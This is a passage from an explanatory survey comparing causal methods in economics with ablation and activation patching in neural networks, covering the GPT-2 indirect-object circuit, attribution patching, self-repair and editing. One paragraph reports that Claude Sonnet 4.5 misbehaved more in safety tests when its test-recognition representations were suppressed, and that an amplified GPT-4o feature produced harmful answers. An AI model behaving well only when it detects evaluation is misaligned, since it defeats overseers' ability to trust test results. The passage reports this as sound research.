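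Difference-in-differences is also useful when researchers deliberately leak benchmark questions to a model. *CleanScore* (2026) trained models on some benchmark questions and compared the change in accuracy on those questions with the change on others. In one study, the leak counted as successful only if it raised relative accuracy on the leaked wording by at least 5 points. It lowered relative accuracy by 22 points instead, so the researchers drew no conclusion from that study about how well their audit detects leaks.

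### Instruments and synthetic controls

Instrumental variables are much rarer in this work. One reason is that a training program uses exactly the texts assigned to it, so there are no always-takers or never-takers to correct for. An instrument might still help researchers study developments that nobody assigns, such as when a network starts to represent sentence structure.

*OrthoFormer* (2026) builds instruments into the network, using activations from earlier in a sequence as instruments for later ones. The method is meant to keep a network from relying on correlations in its data that aren't causal, and does not estimate the effects of a training run. Its instruments are also questionable, because the hidden confounder it targets persists over time and is probably related to the earlier activations too.

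Economists use synthetic controls when only one unit receives a treatment, such as a single state with a new law. They weight untreated states so that their average tracks the treated state before the law, then compare the two afterwards. No published study seems to have done this for a training run. The method needs a pool of similar runs, and developers rarely release several. If they also release the data and settings, repeating the last part of the run without the treatment would usually be more convincing than a synthetic control.

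### Checkpoints, data order and open data

The memorization design requires saved checkpoints, the training texts, their order, and held-out texts known to have stayed out of training. EleutherAI provides most of this for Pythia, but Lesci and colleagues still had to ask the developers whether the validation set had been kept out of training. They also dropped the 2.8-billion-weight model because its checkpoints might not match the published data order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used 18 Pythia variants with 154 checkpoints each.

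The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, is similarly open with its OLMo models. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used 37 public checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of OLMo 2 1B. For the final 50 billion tokens of that model's training, Ai2 also released the starting checkpoint, the training program's internal state, and runs with three seeds. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) used these to repeat only that stage with extra documents chosen by coin flip, with Ai2's own run as the control.

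Natural experiments on language models can require more than open training data. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) lists the training data for OpenLLaMA and StarCoder as well as for Pythia and OLMo, but such a list does not show when each text was used in training. The tokenization design requires the ranked list of subwords beyond the cutoff. Lesci and colleagues could not get this for Pythia or OLMo, so they trained their own models. They built a list of 320,000 subwords, cut it at three different points, and published all of it.

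Outsiders can do much less when developers keep their training data private. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that how well language models recall scholarly references depends on the size of the model and how common the topic is. The researchers had no access to the models' training data, so they used the number of published works on a topic as a rough measure of how often the models had seen it. Newer models also tended to differ in both size and data quality, and the researchers concluded that showing the data had a causal role would take controlled training experiments.

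## Ablation and activation patching inside a trained network

Experiments inside a finished network need its weights but not its training data. They became popular around 2020. Mueller and colleagues suggest that one reason was dissatisfaction with probes, since probing studies seldom tested their claims by intervening.

### Both outcomes for the same prompt

The light-switch solution assumes that a unit's response is stable and that earlier trials don't affect later ones. Holland thought a scientist could make these assumptions plausible but never be certain of them. In a network, a researcher can easily check them by running the same prompt twice, comparing every activation, and confirming that the weights have not changed. Holland's "scientific solution" also works with two units that respond identically, which laboratory scientists try to produce through careful preparation. Copies of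 a network are identical from the start, so researchers in different countries can experiment on the same unit.

Observing both outcomes also makes estimates more precise. The lottery for the extra year of school had a standard error of about $69, even though the effect was the same for everyone, because earnings differed so much from person to person. Anyone who could see both outcomes for a single person would know the effect on that person exactly. With n randomly sampled prompts, a researcher subtracts one outcome from the other within each prompt, so only variation in the effect itself adds uncertainty:

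standard error of the average effect = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the effect, which measures how much it varies between prompts.

Researchers also learn the effect on each prompt they test. Deaton and Cartwright objected that a trial's results may look the same whether a treatment helps everyone a little or helps some people and harms others. With a network, researchers can tell these cases apart by looking at the individual effects. For untested prompts, they still need Holland's "statistical solution", an average over a sample.

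### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

If a is a component's normal activation on a prompt, r is the value that replaces it, and m is some measure of the output, such as the probability of the right answer, then

effect = m(a) − m(r)

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists three common choices for the replacement value r. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of prompts, and interchange or resampling ablation uses the component's activation on a different prompt.

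The choice can matter a lot. Suppose a component's activation is 5 on the prompt of interest but ranges from 1 to 5 on ordinary prompts, with an average of 3. The next component subtracts 3 from its input, and the result is the output.

| Ablation | Activation | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | |
| Zero | 0 | −3 | 5 |
| Mean | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Resampling, from a prompt with activation 1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |

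Zero ablation gives the largest effect here, partly because it produces an output of −3, which no ordinary prompt would. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results from zero ablation and suspected a similar problem, since later components may rely on the average activation as a constant. They switched to mean ablation, which removes information that varies across the chosen prompts but keeps what they all share. The average may still be a value that no prompt produces. Resampling avoids that problem, but its result depends on which prompt supplies the replacement, so researchers usually average over many replacements.

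### Noising and denoising

Researchers can learn more by choosing the second prompt deliberately. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend comparing a clean prompt, which produces the behavior of interest, with a corrupted prompt that differs in one important respect. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", the corrupted one might be "The Louvre is in". Let m measure how strongly the model favors "Rome" over "Paris". Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run, and denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run:

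noising effect = m(clean prompt) − m(clean prompt with the corrupted activation)

denoising effect = m(corrupted prompt with the clean activation) − m(corrupted prompt)

A large noising effect means that the component's clean activation was necessary to maintain the behavior. A large denoising effect means that it was enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that one does not imply the other. Suppose component C reads from components A and B, and only C affects the output:

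| Rule for C | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | Breaks the behavior | Does not restore it |
| C needs either A or B | Does not break it | Restores it |

Noising can therefore miss a component if another can replace it, and denoising can miss one that has an effect only in combination with another. Denoising can also overstate the importance of a late component. In a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because the neuron's clean activation already includes the information the head copied.

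Holland pointed out that every causal effect requires an alternative, which in activation patching is the corrupted prompt. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will reveal components that distinguish the two politicians, but not components that register that the answer should be a country, because those have the same activation on both prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that conclusions could also change with the output measure and the corruption method.

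Activation patching also works on networks that classify sounds. Cirillo and colleagues ran one on a recording of rain, replacing one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a run on a recording of a vacuum cleaner. Replacing the output of the first layer's multilayer perceptron raised the network's score for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed its classification.

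### A circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known result of these methods is the circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2022. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI with 144 attention heads across 12 layers. The model had to supply the next word after text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule gives this answer: find the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that is left.

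Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance using logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities:

logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

Over 100,000 sentences the average difference was 3.56. Raising e to this power gives the ratio of the two probabilities, so the average is equivalent to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time.

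For the corrupted prompts, they used the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". These keep the grammar but remove the repeated name. Changing a head's output normally affects every later head, so Wang and colleagues developed a variant called path patching, which changes only what one component receives from another. They first looked for heads that directly affect the output, then for heads that affect those, and so on back through the network. The resulting circuit has 26 heads:

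| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", detect the first one and signal a repeat |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", use that copy to produce a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
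| Name mover heads | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the right name |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers have been ablated |

Wang and colleagues also used patching to find out what information passes between the groups. The signal about the repeated name could contain the name itself or the position where it first appeared. They patched in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads from sentences that differed in one of these respects. Changing the position reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves did. Changing the name but not the position had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, so the duplicate token and induction heads mainly pass on the position.

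To test the circuit as a whole, they mean-ablated every head outside it. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's performance. In a harder test, they ablated the same heads in both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still agreed. The two agreed when the ablated heads were random sets or whole groups. But when they searched for disagreements, they found sets of heads for which the logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, so the circuit leaves out something important.

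Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to mislead the model. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. They added the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the model then wrongly preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added a sentence that mentioned John instead, as a control, the error rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence for the circuit because the experiment could easily have failed. But they acknowledged that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

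The explanation covers only attention heads. The model could not do the task when Wang and colleagues ablated every multilayer perceptron after the first layer, but they otherwise left the perceptrons intact.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) later retested the heads with both noising and denoising. For the leading name mover, it reports an average effect of 0.29 from noising and 2.58 from denoising, and attributes the gap to interactions between that head and the rest of the network.

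### The cost of testing every component

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and each patch requires its own. Testing 144 heads on 1,000 prompts takes

144 × 1,000 = 144,000 forward passes

and another 2,000 to record the clean and corrupted activations. GPT-2 small has only 124 million weights and the prompts are short, so a single modern chip should finish in minutes. Miguel and Kremer needed two years of school visits to compare one treatment with its absence.

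The computing needed to test every component rises quickly as components get smaller and models get larger. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) considered Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, whose neurons have 2.7 billion activations to patch on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight per token, and training it takes roughly six. By that estimate, patching each activation separately on one such prompt would take about two-thirds as much computing as Chinchilla's training on 1.4 trillion tokens.

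Combinations of heads are harder to test exhaustively than single heads. Testing every pair in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts would take about 10 million forward passes, which is feasible, but there are more than 10⁴³ possible sets of heads. So even in a small network, researchers can only test the combinations they have some reason to suspect.

### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a much cheaper approximation, which grew out of a project at Anthropic. Training programs already use a calculation called a backward pass to find how much the output would change if each number in the network changed very slightly. Attribution patching uses these slopes to predict the effect of a full replacement:

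estimated noising effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × slope at the clean activation

If the activation is a list of numbers, the researcher does this for each number and adds the results. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component on a pair of prompts. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so 1,000 pairs require the equivalent of about 4,000 forward passes instead of 146,000. The number of passes doesn't grow with the number of components, as it does in exact patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the same formula to the connections between components.

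The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly with the activation. Suppose the output is the square of the activation, which is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The slope at 3 is 6, so the estimate is (3 − 1) × 6 = 12.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, because researchers may never look at a component with a low estimate. Kramár and colleagues identify two causes. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a tiny change hardly matters, so the slope is close to zero even though the corrupted activation would redirect the head's attention entirely. A component's direct and indirect effects can also nearly cancel out, so a small error in either one can make a real effect seem to vanish. Kramár and colleagues corrected for both problems, and they recommend ranking components by their estimates,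 then testing the highest-ranked ones with exact patching.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network, not in the component itself. They estimated this curvature with another backward pass and subtracted its effect. In the example with the square, the correction is 4, which gives the right answer of 8. Real networks are more complicated, but a five-step version of the correction reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights.

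Another approach is to measure the error directly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many of the errors on a given prompt have the same sign. They patched a sample of components exactly and adjusted the estimates for all the others by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time for exact tests of the components with the largest estimates. Errors also recurred from prompt to prompt. When the model had to complete factual statements, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in components' average effects by 75 to 79%.

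LaLonde could check nonexperimental estimates of a training program's effect only because someone had already paid for a randomized trial. A researcher studying a neural network can check the estimated effect of any component by running one more forward pass. This is perhaps the clearest methodological advantage over economics, because researchers who can routinely measure their errors can also learn to correct them.

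### Who can intervene on which models

These experiments require access to a model's activations while it runs. Anyone can get this access for a model with published weights, and the language model studies described above used such models, including GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma, Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The largest model Zhang and colleagues used had 32 billion weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of their flagship models. Customers can send these models text and read their replies, but only the companies' staff and any outsiders they invite can ablate or patch a component.

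The companies have used this access for basic research and safety testing. Much of their work concerns features, which are patterns spread over many neurons. Researchers often look for features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts an activation into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. They hope that each number will correspond to one concept. In 2025 Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced its features for Texas with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

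OpenAI reported the same year that amplifying one feature in GPT-4o made the model give harmful answers. Suppressing that feature in versions that had learned to misbehave from bad training examples reduced the misbehavior. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal representations associated with recognizing a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some safety tests, which suggests that its good behavior had depended partly on recognizing that it was being tested. Testing only the model's answers could hardly have shown this. Nobody outside these companies can repeat the experiments on the same models without permission.

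### Exact observations and incomplete understanding

Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* makes the case for optimism. Besides easy intervention and the chance for different teams to study the same network, it lists four advantages over studying brains:

- Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like.
- They know every connection and its strength.
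- Many image networks reuse the same neuron across the whole picture, which leaves far fewer to study.
- Researchers can generate an input that strongly activates a neuron, to learn what causes it to respond.

Olah gives several examples of intervention. Researchers removed trees and windows from computer-generated images by ablating neurons. Others stopped a game-playing program from detecting one kind of enemy without impairing its other abilities. A third group wrote part of an image network from scratch and inserted it into the original. Rebuilding a part is a demanding test of whether someone understands it, and economists can't run that test on a labor market.

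The advantage of having few neurons has not lasted. The early visual layers of the image network that Olah studied have about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough for people to examine each one. The figures for Chinchilla imply that it has about 2.6 million neurons.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further than Olah in describing the advantages. They call observations of networks exact and experiments perfectly reproducible, and note that researchers can intervene at any point. Yet they find that understanding "remains elusive". They write that physicists look for mathematics to describe what they observe, whereas interpretability researchers already have the mathematics and use experiments to find out what it does.

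They think the difficulty is that the variables that would explain a network's behavior are generally not its neurons or weights. Researchers have to propose these variables and then look for them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) likewise praise a degree of access to networks that is impossible with living brains, but think the field is still far from most of its goals. They point out that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things.

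The work on GPT-2 small fits this diagnosis. A computer can test all 144 attention heads in minutes, but Wang and colleagues had to think of using sentences with three names, guess that a name's position might matter more than the name itself, and work out what each group of heads was doing. Even then, they had explained only how a small model handles one kind of sentence, and they could not say what the multilayer perceptrons contributed.

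## Tests of what ablation and patching measure

An ablation shows exactly how a model's output changes when a researcher alters one component. But researchers usually want to know how much the component contributes when nobody interferes with the network. The two can differ if the rest of the network reacts to the ablation, or if the ablation puts the network into a state it would never reach by itself. Researchers can check for both problems by running more interventions.

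### Own effects and interactions

Noising and denoising gave very different effects for the leading name mover head in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues worked out how the two measures are related. In any patching experiment, the component can be clean or corrupted, and so can the rest of the network. Let Y(rest, component) be the output measure for each combination:

own effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

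interaction = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

Denoising measures a component's own effect, while noising measures Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted), which equals the own effect plus the interaction. The interaction is therefore how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt instead of the corrupted one.

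Suppose a behavior depends on two components, A and B, and the output is 1 if the behavior occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

| | Either A or B is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 1 | 1 |
| Only A clean | 1 | 0 |
| Only B clean | 1 | 0 |
| Neither clean | 0 | 0 |
| Own effect of A (denoising) | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | −1 | 1 |
| Noising effect of A | 0 | 1 |

If either component alone is enough to produce the behavior, A's own effect of 1 and its interaction of −1 with B cancel, so noising A has no effect. The same is true of B, so a researcher who noised one component at a time would discard both. If both components are needed, noising gives each an effect of 1, and the two effects add up to twice the whole behavior.

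Both patterns appear in the GPT-2 circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. Effects are in units of logit difference, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Head | Own effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading name mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| Second name mover | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 |
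| An S-inhibition head | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| An induction head | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| A negative name mover | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 |

The second name mover ranks 2nd of 144 heads by denoising but 142nd by noising. Denoising misses other heads in the circuit, leaving eight of the nine that help detect the repeated name out of its top 26. The corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads has little effect while the others still have nothing to detect. A researcher who reports only one ranking will therefore miss a predictable part of the circuit.

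### When the two measures agree

To see how common such disagreements are, Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the two measures across all heads. A correlation of 1 means that both measures put the heads in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
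| Indirect object | The two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Later year | Starting year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | Starting year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the later-year task, the model has to complete text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

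The size of an interaction depends on how far the corrupted prompt moves the component, how far it moves the rest of the network, and how curved the later calculation is. Suppose the component and the rest each add 1 to a sum on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output is the square of the sum. The interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. If each adds only 0.5 on the clean prompt, the interaction falls to 0.5. If the output is the sum itself, the interaction is zero however far the corrupted prompt moves either part.

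Researchers can therefore make the measures agree by choosing nearly identical prompts, but may learn less. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names, both prompts contained a repeated name. None of the four induction heads then ranked in the top 26 under noising, though one had ranked 2nd when they used three unrelated names instead.

Interactions also cast doubt on a common test of circuit-finding methods, in which researchers compile a known program into a network and check whether a method recovers it. Of 129 such networks, 99 had no measurable interactions. A method that does well on them may do much worse on a model trained on text.

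### Ablating everything does less damage

Groups of components interact too. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. Ablating all the heads caused the smaller drop on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

The other 118 heads explain the gap. Ablating them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit was intact, so they were helping, but raised it by about 1.1 with the circuit removed, so they were then pushing the model towards the wrong name. When a researcher replaces the output of every head, the model in effect runs on the corrupted prompt, which mentions neither Mary nor John, so little in its input favours either name. When the researcher replaces only the circuit, the remaining heads still process the original sentence, but the heads that normally use their output have been replaced.

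The usual test of a circuit ablates everything outside it, so it measures the other heads' effect only while the circuit is working. Without the circuit, those heads can have the opposite effect, and effects measured one head at a time do not predict this combined effect.

### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Backup heads compensate for ablations in GPT-2 small, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that a much larger model, with 7 billion weights, also compensates. They used 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the importance of each attention layer in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when a researcher ablates the layer and lets every later layer respond.

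For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation also deprives later layers of information. After the ablation of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late multilayer perceptrons, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the loss.

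Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The 7-billion-weight model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also looked for self-repair, but with single heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the part of the expected drop in the correct token's score that does not occur. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and erratic. Some tokens showed hardly any, while for others the later parts of the network overcorrected, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

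Some of this repair involves no backup component at all. Before a model calculates its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number S that measures the stream's overall size. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer, with nothing after it to compensate:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

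Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and ablating it makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so shrinking the stream by 2% hides more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. Zero ablation, which can change the size of the stream the most, sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been helping.

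Other apparent repair may be part of a network's normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighboring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Ablating a layer in such a model should therefore also remove much of the next layer's opposition to it, which would look like compensation. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

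Those backup heads are a mixed group. Of the eight that Wang and colleagues identified, four behave like name movers. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, the effects of three of those four changed by at most 0.02. The effect of another backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and one head went from harming performance (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). The two studies used different ablations, and Wang and colleagues looked only at each head's direct effect on the output, so the results don't flatly contradict each other, but they show that "backup" is a poor description of some of these heads.

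### Substitution in a market

Markets also compensate. If a city closes one of its two bakeries, the other sells more bread, and total sales may hardly fall. An economist who estimated the closed bakery's sales from the fall in total sales would then wrongly conclude that it had sold almost nothing.

The fall in total sales is still the right figure for a government that wants to know how much less bread people will buy. An engineer who plans to disable a head to stop a harmful output also needs the total effect, including any compensation by other components. The figure is misleading only as a measure of what the bakery or the head did before the intervention.

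The comparison fails in other ways. The second baker sees new customers, wants their money, and may take months to expand. A trained network has no such motive and no time to adapt. Its later layers apply their usual calculations to an unusual input. The baker may also have lived through closures before, whereas ablations never occur in a language model's normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks with spare ones.

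A researcher can separate the two effects by ablating a head twice, first holding every later component at its original value and then letting the later components respond. The difference between the two results is the compensation. An economist would also have trouble running this experiment in the city, because it would require closing one bakery while forcing the other to sell exactly as many loaves as before.

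### Activations the network would never produce

An intervention can also push a network outside its normal range. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a component's natural activations are pairs of numbers within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and outside the circle. Replacing a component's whole activation avoids this problem, but the new activation may still never occur alongside the network's other activations, much as no 20-year-old has thirty years of work experience.

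Grant and colleagues tested three common kinds of intervention on real models, and all three produced activations outside the natural range. This is harmless for most claims about the output if later layers ignore the unusual part of the activation. The danger is that the unusual activation switches on a part of the network that is normally inactive.

They illustrate this with a small invented network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. It has three units and answers A if any of them is active. The researcher subtracts the average activation for class B from the average for class A, then adds the difference to the activations of B inputs to try to make the network answer A.

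| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first kind, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second kind, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention succeeds on both kinds of B, but for the first kind it works through unit 3, which no natural input activates. A researcher who looked only at the answers would think the experiment had revealed how the network recognizes A.

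An intervention can also look harmless on the prompts a researcher tries but change the answer on others, and Grant and colleagues note that nobody can test every context. As a partial remedy for methods that search for the best place to intervene, they propose adding a penalty for activations that differ from natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without making the interventions less successful. They acknowledge that the penalty reduces but does not remove the risk of activating silent pathways, and that they have no general way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

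### The subspace illusion

Many researchers suspect that networks store information in directions, which are weighted combinations of a component's numbers, rather than in whole components. They therefore patch only the value along one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that this can create a new route to the output, even though it seems more precise than replacing a whole activation.

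Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden units take the values x, 0 and x, and

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3 = x

Only unit 3 carries the input to the output. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and unit 2 would affect the output but is always zero. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, giving hidden values of (1, 0, 1), and patches in the value from a run on 5 along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The average of those two units is 0.5 in the first run and 2.5 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the run on 5. The patch works perfectly even though neither unit normally influences the output, because it uses the difference in unit 1 between the two runs to change unit 2, which then changes the output.

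Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. The S-inhibition heads send the name movers information about whether the repeated name came first or second. A multilayer perceptron lies between them, but earlier work had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues applied distributed alignment search to this perceptron and to the residual stream at the same depth. This method adjusts a direction until patching it produces the desired answer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

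| What they patched | Multilayer perceptron | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches give similar results. In the perceptron, most of the effect disappears when the patch leaves out the part of the direction that doesn't affect later computation, and replacing the whole activation slightly improves the model's performance. The perceptron has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions have no effect on anything later.

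Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the results as discoveries about how networks spread information across neurons. They also argue that the test can reject a direction that does carry the signal. In the copying network, unit 3 carries the signal, but if a researcher removes the disconnected part of its direction and patches what is left, the output moves from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

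This calculation depends on the direction's length. Removing part of the direction shortens it, and a patch along a shorter direction has less effect. If the researcher restores it to full length, as the original definition of a patch requires, the output is 5. But the supposedly illusory direction then also gives 5, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this tiny network. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the distinction is artificial there, because relabeling the hidden units would swap the two directions' roles.

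Wu and colleagues argue more convincingly that the GPT-2 experiment found nothing, because the perceptron direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts. But Makelov and colleagues had already pointed out that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the logit difference by almost half is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

Despite their dispute, both teams concluded that the perceptron carries hardly any information about the names' positions. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, it succeeded on about 70% of prompts in the residual stream and 4% in the perceptron. In practice, a direction that works should also pass other tests, such as replacing the component's whole activation. That test could miss two real signals in the same component if they cancel each other out, though Makelov and colleagues think it implausible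 that this happens in perceptron after perceptron.

### Localization and editing

Researchers often look for the place where a model stores a fact, then edit that place to confirm it. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching called causal tracing to trace facts to particular multilayer perceptrons. They then changed a perceptron's weights so that the model would, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit has a simple form:

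new output of the perceptron = old output + (b · activation) × a

Here b is a vector chosen so that b · activation is large when the text is about the Eiffel Tower and small otherwise, and a is a vector that makes the model answer "Rome". If the edit succeeds, it seems natural to conclude that the perceptron had stored the tower's location.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested that inference by editing other layers too. Causal tracing did not predict where edits worked best, and edits succeeded even in layers where tracing indicated the fact was not stored. Many earlier studies had checked a location by editing it, which does not show whether editing elsewhere would have worked as well or better.

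Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation by showing that such an edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along a single direction, so it can open a dormant pathway in almost any perceptron between the subject and the answer. In GPT-2 XL, they found directions that made the model give the wrong city, and the effect again disappeared when they removed the disconnected part or replaced the perceptron's whole activation. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to and tested on the same pair of facts, so it was trained only to return a particular answer. That is a fair criticism of the directions as explanations of how the model recalls facts. It also supports the main point that successfully changing one answer is weak evidence about where a fact is stored.

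In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) made the comparison stricter. They adapted methods for aligning whole models and used them to search for the best possible edit at each location. In one case where the evidence for a location looked strong, the best edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the full model. They conclude that a successful edit gives "little to no evidence" that its location encodes the behavior.

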